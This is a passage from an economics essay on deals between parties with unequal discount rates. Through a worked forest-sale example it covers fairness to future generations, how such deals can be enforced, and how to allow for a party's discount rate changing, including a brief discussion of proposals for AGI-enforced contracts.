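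Hayashi and Lombardi describe a stricter test proposed by the economists Feng and Ke. It treats a person's present and future selves as distinct individuals, and counts a change as a definite improvement only if every individual in every generation prefers it. A two-phase deal with a handover in year 40 fails this test, because the people who depend on the seller in year 41 get nothing instead of the £500,000 a year they would have had without the deal.

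Some of those people are already alive when the seller signs. A child who is ten at the signing will be fifty at the handover. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) makes the same point about discounting in general. With a rate of 3% and 25 years between generations, a policy that discounts wellbeing gives the lifetime welfare of people over fifty twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's, though all three generations may be alive at once. At the forest seller's 5%, the ratios are about 3.5 and 12. A designer can at least give the young, or someone who speaks for them, a vote on the sale.

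One can also defend letting the living bind those who come later. The seller's members could have spent their whole endowment without making any contract and left their successors nothing. Most people receive what their predecessors leave, including debts on a house or a city's bonds. If no sale could outlast the people who made it, an impatient party could never sell the far future. And successors may benefit from the early goods if the seller used them to build schools or clear slums.

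This case is strongest for money that the seller was free to spend. It is much weaker for things that successors need to live decently, or that the seller held for their sake. For example, a community that sells its descendants' only home harms them more than if it had only left them a smaller inheritance.

A seller can often compensate its successors and still come out ahead. In the deal with a handover in year 40, the seller receives an extra £500,000 a year until then. If it invests about £216,000 of that each year at 3%, it will have £16.7 million by the handover, enough to pay its successors £500,000 a year for ever, so they lose nothing. That leaves the seller an extra £284,000 a year to spend for forty years, worth about £4.9 million at its own discount rate, compared with a net gain of £7.3 million if it left its successors nothing.

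This works only if the seller can earn such a return and the buyer wants this particular forest, not just its income. The seller has no selfish reason to save, because at 5% it would rather spend every pound. The bargain therefore has to require the seller to invest, and someone other than the seller should hold the money.

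## Making the bargain hold

A seller can break the bargain even if its aims are consistent and it has no regrets. It gets its early goods first, so each year it has less to gain by carrying on, while the buyer has more to gain. Enforcement therefore mostly concerns the seller.

### When the seller would rather leave

Suppose the forest's two owners, who discount at 5% and 1% a year, agree on a two-phase deal with a handover in year 40. Suppose too that either can leave at any time and go back to its old half of the income. In year t the seller has 40 − t years of full income ahead of it and nothing after that. It prefers its old half once

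1 − e^(-0.05(40 − t)) < 1/2, so 40 − t < ln 2 ÷ 0.05, or about 14 years.

The seller therefore wants to leave the deal from about year 26 onward. Going back to half each is always worth £10 million to the seller and £50 million to the buyer. The table shows what the rest of the deal is worth to each.

| Year | Rest of the deal, to the seller | Rest of the deal, to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £17.3 million | £67.0 million |
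| 20 | £12.6 million | £81.9 million |
| 26 | £10.1 million | £86.9 million |
| 30 | £7.9 million | £90.5 million |
| 35 | £4.4 million | £95.1 million |
| 40 | £0 | £100 million |

The seller wants to leave even though its discount rate is still 5%. A buyer that foresees this will refuse the deal, because it would get nothing for 26 years and then half the income. That is worth £38.5 million today, compared with £50 million if it refuses. Changing the handover date doesn't help, because the seller always wants to leave about 14 years before the handover. With a handover in year 20, it would leave in year 6.

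A gradual division doesn't solve the problem either. In the logarithmic case, the seller's share falls from 83% towards zero. Between years 16 and 17, the seller starts to prefer going back to a fixed half, even though it still gets about 72% of the income then, because its share will keep falling.

If the seller instead sells its income from year 100 onwards for cash, it has nothing more to gain from the bargain once the money arrives. But the temptation to break its promise is tiny at first, because keeping it costs the seller only about £67,000 in present value just after the sale. That cost rises to £820,000 in year 50 and £10 million in year 100. The buyer would therefore learn very little from fifty years of good behaviour about what the seller will do when the claim falls due.

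### How much doubt the buyer can bear

A real buyer won't know for certain whether the seller will leave. Suppose that in each year before the handover there is a chance h that the buyer loses the forest for good, and that it then gets nothing at all. To the buyer, this works just like a higher discount rate. It accepts a handover in year T only if

e^(-(0.01 + h)T) > 1/2, so h < ln 2 ÷ T − 0.01.

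For a handover in year 40, the yearly chance has to be below about 0.7%, or about 25% over the forty years. The buyer could tolerate 2.5% a year for a handover in year 20, but only 0.4% a year for one in year 50.

These limits depend on what would happen if the deal failed. If the buyer could go back to its half whenever the deal collapsed, it would accept a handover in year 40 with a yearly chance of collapse of up to about 3%. If the danger continued forever after the handover, because the seller might come back and seize the forest, the limit would fall to about 0.2%.

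Doubt about whether the bargain will hold also reduces the gains from trade, and enough doubt eliminates them. If the buyer sees a 2% chance each year that the bargain will fail, it won't wait beyond year 23. At 4%, its apparent discount rate is 5%, the same as the seller's, so no handover date suits both.

The less a buyer pays, the more risk it can accept that the claim will fail. A buyer that pays £3.1 million for the income from year 100 can tolerate a yearly chance of about 1.8% that the claim fails before then. At £9.2 million, it can tolerate only about 0.7%. A seller that wants a high price therefore has its own reason to make the promise believable.

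### Why more patience does not help

Economists usually model promises that no court enforces as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. When all the players discount the future at the same rate and are patient enough, they can sustain any average of a single round's outcomes that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, a result called the "folk theorem". This works because a player who breaks the arrangement gains only briefly, and the others can then punish it for a long time.

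Lehrer and Pauzner showed that unequal discount rates usually make larger payoffs possible. In any one year, the two owners' shares of the forest's income can't add up to more than 100%. But if the seller hands over the forest in year 40, the seller values its part at 86% of the whole forest and the buyer values its part at 67%, a total of 153%.

But the folk theorem no longer holds in its usual form. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many trades across time that look good to both players at the start cannot be sustained, "no matter how patient the players are". The larger payoffs require the impatient player to do well first and badly later, and it may do better on its own during the bad years.

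Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, gives the exact condition. Let g(t) be a player's payoff in round t, d the weight it gives to the next round, and m what it can secure alone even if the others do their worst. Then in every round τ, it must be true that

(1 − d) × [g(τ) + d g(τ+1) + d² g(τ+2) + …] ≥ m.

The left side is the player's average payoff from that round on. For the seller in year 30, it is 39% of the income. If m is 50%, the plan fails, even though the seller's average from year 0 was 86%.

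Making both owners more patient in the same proportion does not stop the seller from wanting to leave. Suppose both become ten times more patient, with rates of 0.5% and 0.1%. A handover in year 400 now suits them exactly as well as one in year 40 did before, and the seller wants to leave from about year 261, ten times later than before. The seller's temptation depends on the ratio between the two rates, which the theorems keep fixed while letting both players become very patient.

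Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, give a small numerical example. In every round, two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 5 each. If neither does, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 2. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing, and the other gets 9 if they are the first player or 7 if they are the second.

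Suppose the first player is much less patient. Ideally, it would take its 9s in the early rounds and let the second player take 7s in every later round, and each would get nearly its maximum. But the first player can always secure 4 a round by refusing to cooperate, so its later rounds must average at least 4. The second player can then get at most 5.4 a round, when both cooperate in four rounds out of five and the second player takes its 7 in the other. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the players can sustain payoffs close to 9 and 5.4 if both are patient enough and the second is sufficiently more patient than the first. The players can't sustain 8.9 and 6.9 at any discount rates.

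The condition is demanding, but very patient players can sustain, at least approximately, any plan that meets it at every date, using only punishments they would really carry out. Shortening the rounds has the same effect as making the players more patient, so frequent inspections help, because each side can respond before the other has gained much.

#### More parties and poorer information

Chen and Takahashi (2012), in *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting*, extended the result to more than two players. They assume that no two players have equivalent preferences over the whole game because, as Sugaya explains, the other players need a reward for punishing someone who breaks the agreement. If one of the punishers wants exactly what the culprit wants, any reward for that punisher also rewards the culprit. Two players who differ only in how soon they want things don't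 cause this problem.

Chen and Takahashi's result also requires each player's future payoff to stay strictly above what that player could secure alone. A designer should therefore leave a margin above that level, because a party that is indifferent between staying and leaving has no reason to stay.

Sugaya's extension covers players who can't observe each other directly. Suppose the forest's owners see only a yearly report of timber income. A poor year might be due to a storm, the seller secretly selling some trees or the buyer neglecting the roads. Sugaya proves that very patient players can still achieve the same set of trades if the public information meets two main conditions. Players must be able to tell from it which of any two players is more likely to have cheated, and whether those who are supposed to punish a culprit are doing so. They can then punish without wasting any income,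 by shifting future income from the more likely culprit to the other player. For the forest, separate accounts for felling and road repairs would be more useful than one total.

Dasgupta and Ghosh say that the players should punish a breach for a limited time and then resume the plan where they left off. Those who carried out the punishment are rewarded in the final phase. In the forest example, a seller that withheld a road or a set of accounts in year 12 would lose some income and then carry on from year 12. If the first breach ended the contract instead, the seller could breach on purpose to get out, which it will want to do from year 26.

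These theorems prove that good arrangements exist, but players may not find them, and never trading is usually an equilibrium too. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024) reports some encouraging laboratory results, in which impatient players often took the higher payoffs first and patient players took them afterwards.

### Why threats barely move an impatient party

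A threat can keep a seller from leaving only if the seller cares about what happens at the time of the punishment.

*Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) models this with a farmer who grows wheat and a sheriff who demands part of the harvest. The sheriff first uses some of its own wheat to acquire the means of punishment and names a demand. The farmer then hands over the wheat or refuses, and any punishment comes one period later. If the farmer would lose P from the punishment and gives the next period a weight of d, the farmer will hand over at most d × P.

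A sheriff who can see that the farmer is impatient demands less, and also spends less on punishment because the spending brings in less. If the punishment grows with the square root of what the sheriff spends, a farmer who puts half as much weight on the next period faces a quarter of the demand. Patience is a weakness in Levine and colleagues' model, because a patient party gives more weight to a later punishment. They contrast this with Rubinstein's bargaining model, where a patient party does better because it can wait for a better offer.

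The same immunity that protects the farmer from extortion also makes it hard to hold the forest's seller to a promise. A £10 million fine for breaking the deal deters the seller as much as an immediate fine of £6.1 million if it comes ten years later, £820,000 if it comes after fifty years, and £67,000 if it comes after a hundred. If the seller could gain £10 million by refusing the handover and a court took ten years to decide, the fine would have to be more than £16.5 million to deter it. If the court took thirty years, the fine would have to be about £45 million, which the seller might not have.

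A deposit that the seller loses on the day it leaves avoids this delay. To keep the seller in the deal, the deposit has to be worth more to it than £2.1 million in year 30, £5.6 million in year 35 and £10 million at the handover. The seller also needs something to lose after the handover, because if the buyer returns the deposit in year 40, the seller may still be able to force its way back to a half share in year 41.

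### A permanent minimum for the seller

Suppose the seller keeps a share f of the income for ever and the buyer gets the rest from year T. Compared with keeping their old halves, the seller gains at signing if (1 − f)e^(-0.05T) is less than 1/2, and the buyer gains if (1 − f)e^(-0.01T) is more than 1/2. The handover must therefore fall between

ln(2(1 − f)) ÷ 0.05 and ln(2(1 − f)) ÷ 0.01 years.

To make the deal self-enforcing, the designer sets the seller's minimum, f, equal to what the seller would get if it broke the deal. Before the handover, the seller is better off staying, because it gets everything until the handover and f afterwards. After the handover, it gets f whether it stays or leaves, so in practice the minimum should be slightly higher than what it would get by leaving.

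| Seller's permanent minimum | Workable handover dates | Most the seller can get | Most the buyer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Years 14 to 69 | £19.4 million | £87.1 million |
| 10% | Years 12 to 59 | £19.0 million | £80.0 million |
| 20% | Years 9 to 47 | £18.5 million | £72.8 million |
| 30% | Years 7 to 34 | £17.4 million | £65.4 million |
| 40% | Years 4 to 18 | £15.2 million | £57.9 million |
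| 50% | None | £10.0 million | £50.0 million |

(The first row assumes that someone else enforces the deal or that a seller that leaves gets nothing.)

A seller that can always go back to its old half needs a minimum of 50%, which leaves nothing to trade. So a permanent minimum can work only if something first makes the seller's fallback worse than its old half, such as a court that would award it only 20% after a breach.

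If every breakdown left the seller with 20% and the buyer with 80%, the buyer would do best to cause one on the first day. The contract therefore has to base the split on who broke the agreement, so that a seller that leaves gets 20% and a buyer that leaves gets no more than its original half.

A 20% minimum leaves the seller with no reason to leave, but it costs the buyer about £11 million. Without a minimum, a handover in year 40 gives the seller £17.3 million and the buyer £67.0 million. With the minimum, a handover between years 35 and 36 is worth the same to the seller but gives the buyer only £56.1 million. The minimum is worth its cost if the buyer would otherwise face more than about a 16% chance of losing everything.

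The ban on selling the minimum or borrowing against it protects the buyer too, since a seller that had already spent its minimum would have nothing to lose by breaking the bargain. The minimum may also have to be more than the seller needs to avoid hardship, since a seller that could survive on 10% but seize 20% will want 20%.

If the owners can invest outside the forest, they have a cheaper option. The fund that compensates the seller's successors with £500,000 a year from year 40 can also protect the buyer if it pays only while the buyer holds the forest undisturbed. The seller then has no reason to leave the bargain before or after the handover, even if it could always reclaim its half. The buyer gets the whole forest in year 40 and keeps its £67.0 million. This requires a reliable trustee to hold the fund.

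A different kind of contract may suit a seller that keeps working for the buyer after the handover, for example by managing the forest. *Impatience versus Incentives* (Opp and Zhu, 2015) studies long-term contracts between an employer and a less patient worker, and finds that the best ones generally alternate between favouring the employer and favouring the worker. An earlier version (Zhu and Opp, 2014) explains that the difference in patience is a reason to favour the employer in the long run, while the need to keep the worker motivated is a reason to favour the worker. A seller that still has work to do may therefore need occasional periods when the contract favours it, in addition to its minimum.

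### Giving the buyer control

The seller can easily leave the two-phase deal because it already has the forest. The owners could give the buyer control in year 26, before the seller wants to leave, and have the buyer pay the seller the income until year 40.

The buyer is then the one tempted to cheat, since it could gain about £13.1 million by keeping the last fourteen years' income. But a patient party is much easier to deter because it cares more about later penalties. For the buyer, a £30 million penalty that arrived thirty years after the breach would be as bad as losing £22.2 million immediately, which is more than enough to deter it. For the seller, which could gain up to £10 million by refusing to hand over the forest, the same penalty would be only as bad as losing £6.7 million immediately. If one party has to be able to cheat, it should usually be the patient one.

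This reasoning assumes that somebody will be able to punish the buyer decades later. If nobody could, the seller would have given up its only protection. Handing over control on the first day would be even riskier, because a buyer that could keep the whole forest would value doing so at £100 million and keeping its word at £67 million.

Dividing by region avoids a handover, but the seller still has a motive to break the deal. When its old plantation stops producing in year 40, it will want a share of the buyer's young one, though taking that share would usually be harder and more conspicuous than refusing to hand over something it already held.

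### Courts and trustees

A court, a trustee or a stronger government can make the seller's fallback worse than its old half, but only if it still exists when the seller wants to leave. An institution with a 0.7% chance of failing each year has about an even chance of lasting 95 years. For a handover in year 40, that yearly risk alone uses up all the doubt the buyer can tolerate, leaving no room for fires, corrupt judges or changes in the law.

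Courts may not enforce the contract. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers agreements, made before a rapid advance in AI, to share future wealth and power. It warns that contracts over future income typically aren't enforceable under common law, and suggests the parties might need private arbitration and enforcement with the help of AI. It also proposes safeguards, including proof that the parties understand the deal, a cap on the share of future resources they can stake, and a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

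The cap works like a permanent minimum, so it would make enforcement easier as well as protecting the seller. The power to void a deal could make enforcement harder. A community that signed away its only planet because an adviser misread its motives should have a way out, but any seller in year 27 has a reason to claim that it misunderstood the bargain. A judge should therefore rely on evidence recorded at signing, such as the seller's answers to questions about its motives, and ignore the fact that the seller now wants to leave.

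### When defence is easier than attack

There may be no court to enforce bargains over planets or galaxies. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that one reason a division might last is that each side can fortify its own part if resources are much easier to hold than to capture. MacAskill's essay on what could lock in the course of the far future, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), similarly suggests that a strong advantage for defenders could maintain a balance of power indefinitely.

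In a two-phase deal, though, the defender's advantage helps the seller, which holds the goods until the handover. A seller that could easily fortify the forest would be safer in refusing to leave, and the buyer would have no way to claim what it was owed. Strong defence is therefore a good reason to divide by region from the start, or to transfer control early, rather than rely on a single late handover.

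Nardo doubts that defence will always be easier. People with exotic values could easily conquer the resources near Earth if they came to want them, and people with mundane values could conquer distant ones. Neither Nardo nor MacAskill has much evidence about whether technology will make attack or defence easier millions of years from now, so a designer would be unwise to depend on defence being easier.

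### "Iron-clad contracts"

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful. In Forethought's essay on compromise, they write that superintelligence "could enable iron-clad contracts", which would let parties that don't trust each other trade. They also expect the cost of making such deals to be very small compared with the gains.

MacAskill explains how this might work in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He draws on Forethought's *AGI and lock in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals far into the future. The parties would write down their agreement and train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it. They would give the AGI real power, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the agreement and to consult the AGI in a dispute. They would store copies of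 the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. From time to time, they would reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal.

Two countries making a treaty would also each have to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in understanding what goes on inside an AI system.

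Such an enforcer would still be there in year 26, with the same instructions, and could enforce the contract against a seller that tried to leave. If the contract left that seller nothing, the deal would need no permanent minimum, and any handover date between years 14 and 69 would be possible again. An impatient seller should also be willing to accept the enforcer at the start, because it gains £7.3 million from a credible handover in year 40 and nothing from a promise the buyer doesn't believe.

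The difficulty is at the start, when each side must check that the enforcer has the agreed goal and that the other side hasn't kept forces outside the enforcer's control. A hidden flaw in the enforcer would be far worse than a corrupt judge, because the same system would also command the police. The enforcer would also carry out a bad bargain as strictly as a good one. The community that wanted one planet for a million years would lose it in year 1,000, and could appeal only if the contract had provided for a court.

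Credible commitment is also dangerous because a party that can bind itself to keep a promise can probably bind itself to carry out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. The parties would have to agree on a ban on extortion before giving anyone the means to make unbreakable commitments.

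Nardo also lists long-term contracts among the reasons a division might last, especially if an AI that can make credible commitments controls the resources. But the essay gives equal space to the possibility that it won't last, because agreements made today might not bind whoever exists in the far future, and a party that comes to care more about a resource it gave up will try to capture it. AI enforcement might solve the first problem if the verification works. Changing values are harder to plan for, because a permanent minimum that was enough for the seller at signing may be too small once the seller's values have changed.

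## Providing for changes in discount rates

The forest's two owners signed a forty-year deal when one discounted at 5% a year and the other at 1%. Neither can promise to discount at the same rate twenty years later. A change in a party's discount rate after signing, called drift, can break a deal that both parties intended to keep.

### Drift halfway through the deal

In year 20 the seller has twenty more years of full income ahead of it, and the buyer gets everything after that. At a discount rate of 5%, those twenty years are worth 63% of the whole forest to the seller. If its rate has fallen to 1%, they are worth only 18%. Its old half would be worth 50% at any discount rate, so it now wants to leave the bargain. The lower rate raises the value of the seller's remaining years from £12.6 million to £18.1 million, but it raises the value of its old half from £10 million to £50 million.

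Suppose the seller's rate stays at 5% and the buyer's rises from 1% to 5%. To the buyer, the income from year 40 onwards falls from 82% of the forest's value to 37%. That is less than the buyer's half share, so the buyer wants to stop paying.

With n years left until the handover, the seller prefers the deal to its old half only if its discount rate is above ln 2 ÷ n, and the buyer prefers it only if its own rate is below this threshold.

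| Year | Years left | The seller wants to leave below, and the buyer above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 6.9% |

The line rises as the handover approaches, so the buyer has more and more room to change and the seller has less and less. (It passes 5% around year 26, which is why the seller wants to leave then even without drift.)

A seller that becomes patient in year 20 can't afford to buy back everything it sold. It has already spent the extra money from the first twenty years, and its income from the next twenty is worth only £18.1 million. The half it sold of the income from year 40 onwards is worth £40.9 million to the buyer. If the seller gave up all of its income until year 40, it could buy back 44% of what it sold, but it would have nothing to live on in the meantime. If it can invest outside the forest at 3%, it could replace the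 lost income for about £9.1 million, but it still wouldn't get the forest.

An impatient buyer is in a better position because it owns something other people want. By year 20, a buyer that now discounts at 5% values its claim at only £7.4 million, but an investor content with a 3% return would pay £18.3 million for it. That is also more than the £10 million the buyer would get by going back to its half. The contract should therefore let the buyer sell its whole position. The seller loses nothing as long as the new holder takes over the same duties, but the sale requires a patient outsider with money.

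### Why a party's rate might change

#### Reflection

People who think hard about discounting may come to reject it, as Ramsey did. In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo imagines people with modest, near-term values discussing physics with superintelligent advisers and starting to see the world in terms that give no special status to "here" and "now". They might then find it harder to favour the near future. But Nardo expects some values to resist such reflection. Someone who wants to protect their family, for example, might oppose any process that would weaken that desire.

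Forethought's essay on compromise argues that more reflection could drive people further apart. Two people who start in the same place and walk in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People's values may look similar today partly because nobody has reflected very much. So there is reason to expect values to drift as people reflect, but it is hard to predict in which direction. The experts whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed had presumably thought about discounting more than most people, and they still disagreed about pure time preference.

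Nardo suggests that different values might change in parallel and so keep their differences. Even then, a bargain with a fixed handover date could still break down. If both owners' rates halved in year 20, the seller's would fall to 2.5%, below the 3.5% at which it wants to leave the bargain.

#### Wealth

Fisher thought that poverty makes people impatient because their present needs are more urgent. Hirofumi Uzawa assumed the opposite, that people discount more steeply as they become better off, in a 1968 paper later reprinted as *Time preference, the consumption function, and optimum asset holdings* (2010). Fukao and Hamada (1989), in *The Fisherian Time Preference and the Evolution of Capital Ownership Patterns*, combined the two and assumed that people on middle incomes are the most patient.

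The evidence favours Fisher. *On Decreasing Impatience* cites three studies from the 1990s that found less impatience among people with more wealth or income. Uzawa's assumption that people become less patient as they get richer is popular in theory largely because it keeps models stable. Under that assumption, people stop saving at some point as they get richer, so no one ends up with all the wealth.

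The effect of wealth on patience matters for a two-phase deal, in which the seller is rich and the buyer is poor until the handover. If Fisher was right, the seller's wealth makes it more patient and the buyer's poverty makes it less patient, so both become more inclined to leave. If Uzawa was right, the opposite happens, and the deal becomes safer each year until the handover. Since the evidence leans towards Fisher, the buyer should probably keep some income during the first phase. But that evidence comes from households, and a trust with a professional board may not become impatient just because its income falls.

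Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, studied how assumptions about patience affect promises that no court enforces. Their players can start out identical and come to differ in patience because of what happens during the game. If doing well makes players more patient, any gap between them grows, and an efficient plan gives the one who is ahead more and more of the later goods. The other eventually does better by leaving. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do, the only efficient outcome such players can sustain is for both to cooperate in every round, because then no gap opens.

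If doing well makes players less patient, their discount rates rise and fall in turn, and it is efficient for them to take turns doing well. In the prisoner's dilemma, if neither player wants to leave a plan at the start, then neither will want to leave it later. Kochov and Song show that even under Fisher's assumption, sufficiently patient players can sustain some trade across time, though less than the efficient amount.

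#### Patience that people acquire

Patience may also be something people can work at. Becker and Mulligan (1994), in *On the Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, model a consumer who spends effort on caring more about future wellbeing, and they examine how wealth, addiction and the risk of death affect the result. (This is Gary Becker, not the Becker who confirmed Ramsey's conjecture.)

*Investment in time preference and long-run distribution* (Hayashi, 2019) extends the idea to families that invest in patience continuously, mainly through education. Their "patience capital" decays at a steady rate unless they keep investing to maintain it, and the more of it they have, the lower their discount rate. A family could in theory settle at a level of patience and wealth where its discount rate equals the interest rate, but this balance is unstable. A family that starts slightly above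 that level invests more in patience, saves more and keeps getting richer. One that starts slightly below it stops investing in patience, and its patience decays until the family has lost everything.

Hayashi cites experiments in which education changed people's time preferences, but says the exact causes are still unclear. If the effect is real, a seller that spends its early goods on schools will raise a more patient generation, which is more likely to resent the sale. The buyer would then have a selfish reason to hope the seller spends those goods on something else.

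#### Selection

Even if no individual changes, patient people and institutions might gradually replace impatient ones. In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that competition has slowly favoured longer planning. Predators plan a chase, farmers plan a year ahead, and modern organisations manage modest plans over a few years. Hanson expects that if competition continues, units that can care about and plan for the distant future will eventually dominate. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he adds that such units will have to spend much of their effort staying competitive, because a disadvantage that hardly matters over a year can be fatal over a century.

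Natural selection may not favour complete patience, though. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, calculates that selection should produce a long-term interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year, and that young adults should discount faster than their elders. At 2%, the forest's seller would want to leave in year 20.

Being good at planning is also different from having a low discount rate. *Future Orientedness* (Knowles and Postlewaite 2023) used attitudes to planning that American families reported in the 1970s to predict how fast their wealth grew many years later. It concluded that the differences had more to do with effective planning than with discounting. Selection could therefore make excellent planners common without making people more patient than their ancestors.

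Hanson offers an argument rather than a measured trend. Forty years is probably too short for much selection among institutions, but over a thousand years it would be rash to assume that whoever represents the seller will be as impatient as the people who signed the agreement.

### Expecting to change and doubting the present rate

If the relief fund predicts that its trustees in year 20 will be patient, does that give today's trustees a reason to refuse the sale?

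A prediction that future trustees will be more patient doesn't by itself give today's trustees a reason to change what they want. If they are sure that they should discount at 5%, they learn from it only that other people will run the fund by other standards. They may even have a reason to sell more now, before those people take over. The buyer does have to take the prediction into account, because a seller that has become patient will want to leave the bargain.

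Doubt is different. If today's trustees think there is a one-in-ten chance that the right rate is 0.1%, that possibility is part of their present judgement and should affect their present weights. The standard method comes from Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, which concerned doubt about the future return on capital. It averages the weights that the possible rates imply, instead of averaging the rates. With a 90% credence in 5% and 10% in 0.1%, the weight of year t is

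0.9 × e^(-0.05t) + 0.1 × e^(-0.001t).

| Year | Weight if certain of 5% | Weight with 10% credence in 0.1% | Constant rate that gives the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.0067 | 0.097 | 2.3% |
| 500 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.06 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.04 | 0.3% |

By year 500 the 5% term has almost vanished, and nearly all the weight comes from the possibility to which the seller gave a one-in-ten chance. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, a later chapter by Weitzman, applies the method to pure time preference itself. In its model, the expected harm from future warming can grow without limit if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. Governments take a version of the argument seriously. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, Britain and France have adopted discount rates that decline over time for public projects.

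A seller that is certain of a 5% discount rate would sell its half of the income from year 100 onwards for £67,000. With the 10% doubt, it would want £45 million, but the buyer would pay at most £18.4 million. The seller would also refuse any handover before about year 528, while the buyer would accept year 69 at the latest.

But this depends on how the seller compares the two possibilities. Weitzman's averaging gives a pound today the same importance whichever rate is right, so the forest matters fifty times as much if the right rate is 0.1% as it does if the right rate is 5%. If the seller instead gave the whole forest the same importance at both rates, its earliest acceptable handover would move only from year 14 to year 16. Neither choice is obviously correct, so a designer should find out which one the seller means before telling it that its doubts rule out a sale.

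Uncertainty about the discount rate must also persist to have this effect. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) makes this point about interest rates, using two centuries of American data. If the seller's rate were drawn afresh each year, with a 10% chance of 0.1% and a 90% chance of 5%, the high and low rates would average out. The weight of year 500 would then be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, instead of the 0.06 it has when the rate is drawn once and kept. A seller whose patience only fluctuates from year to year should therefore discount the far future at close to its usual rate.

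If trustees expect better arguments to make them patient, they should wonder whether those arguments are already right. They have less reason to doubt their current impatience if they expect to change because they will be rich or because different people will replace them. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, models planners who are unsure of their ethical judgements and admit that these may change. Even when their theories are quite different, the planners all agree on the long-run discount rate. Two owners like this could still trade early goods for slightly later ones, but they would have little reason to trade over the far future.

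#### How a seller can act on a prediction

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) describes three ways to plan when tastes will change. A naive party follows its present preferences and makes a new plan when they change. A sophisticated party predicts what it will do later and chooses its first step accordingly. A resolute party sticks to its original plan even though it no longer likes that plan.

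For some preferences the naive and sophisticated plans are the same. With logarithmic value, a seller spends 5% of its remaining budget each year until its rate changes, whether or not it expected the change. Selden and Wei show that in such cases the party behaves like one whose tastes never change, and market traders can't exploit it.

Traders can generally profit from a party whose discount rate changes predictably. A trader who foresees the forest seller's drift could buy the seller's half of the income from year 40 for as little as £1.4 million at signing, then offer it back in year 20. By then the seller discounts at 1% and would give up everything it had left, worth £18.1 million, for less than half of the claim.

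### Terms that allow for drift

The table compares several ways to protect a seller whose discount rate falls to 1% in year 20. The gains are valued at signing, using each owner's original discount rate and assuming no drift. The figure to compare with the last column is £50 million, which is what the seller's old half would be worth to it in year 20.

| Provision | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | What a seller at 1% has in year 20 |
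|---|---|---|---|
| None | £7.3 million | £17.0 million | £18.1 million |
| Seller keeps a tenth of the forest for ever | £7.6 million | £10.3 million | £26.3 million |
| Half the sale now, half in year 20 | £5.0 million | £15.5 million | £34.1 million |
| Option to buy back the later half for £10 million in year 20 | £7.3 million | £17.0 million | £49.1 million |
| Savings fund that replaces the later half | £4.9 million | £17.0 million | £55.1 million |

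If the seller keeps a tenth of the forest, the buyer loses far more than the seller gains, and a seller that becomes patient still has far less than the half it used to own. Keeping a tenth is therefore a poor way to protect the seller against changes in its discount rate.

In the staged sale, the owners put half of the forest into a two-phase deal at signing and share the rest equally. In year 20 they put the remaining half into a second forty-year deal if the seller still wants to. If the seller's discount rate hasn't changed, waiting reduces its gain by about a third and the buyer's by about a tenth. The seller bears most of the loss because it is more impatient. A staged sale also gives both owners twenty years to find out whether the other keeps its word.

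#### Buy-back options

The buy-back option appears free only because the table assumes that nobody uses it. If there is a one-in-five chance that the seller becomes patient, the option costs the buyer £5.1 million in expectation, nearly a third of the buyer's gain, and the buyer will want something in return. The owners also have to fix the price in advance, because a price set in year 20 could be anything up to all the seller has.

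A buy-back option helps a seller that doubts its own discount rate, but works against one that only expects its successors to disagree. A seller that is certain of its 5% rate shouldn't want the option even for free. Its successors would give up about ten and a half years of income to pay £10 million. By the founders' standards in year 20, that income is worth £8.2 million, while the claim it buys is worth only £3.7 million.

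#### Savings

The same savings fund could compensate the seller's successors or reward the seller for keeping the bargain, and it reduces the seller's gain by about a third. It is the only provision in the table that leaves a patient seller with more than its old half would be worth, so it removes the seller's reason to leave the bargain. But it depends on an outside investment that pays 3%.

#### Renegotiation

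The owners can change the deal without a clause allowing it if both want to, which could easily happen if both their discount rates change. Suppose that by year 20 the seller discounts at 1% and the buyer at 5%, so each holds the goods the other now wants. They can reverse the deal so that the buyer takes all the income first and the forest later returns to the seller. Both would be better off than under the original terms if the forest returned at any date between about year 29 and year 191. A contract that banned all changes would prevent this.

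If only one side's discount rate changes and the two rates become equal, the sides have nothing to gain by trading early goods for later ones. A clause that lets one side demand new terms then only transfers wealth to that side. It also encourages false claims that a rate has changed, since nobody can observe a discount rate directly.

### When only one party knows its own rate

In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) study contracts for a borrower whose patience changes in ways only the borrower can observe. Each period, the borrower learns a new discount factor, which is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. These discount factors are drawn independently. At least two lenders compete to offer a contract that covers the whole relationship. The borrower reports its discount factor each period, and the contract sets what it may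 consume. Both sides are fully committed once the borrower accepts.

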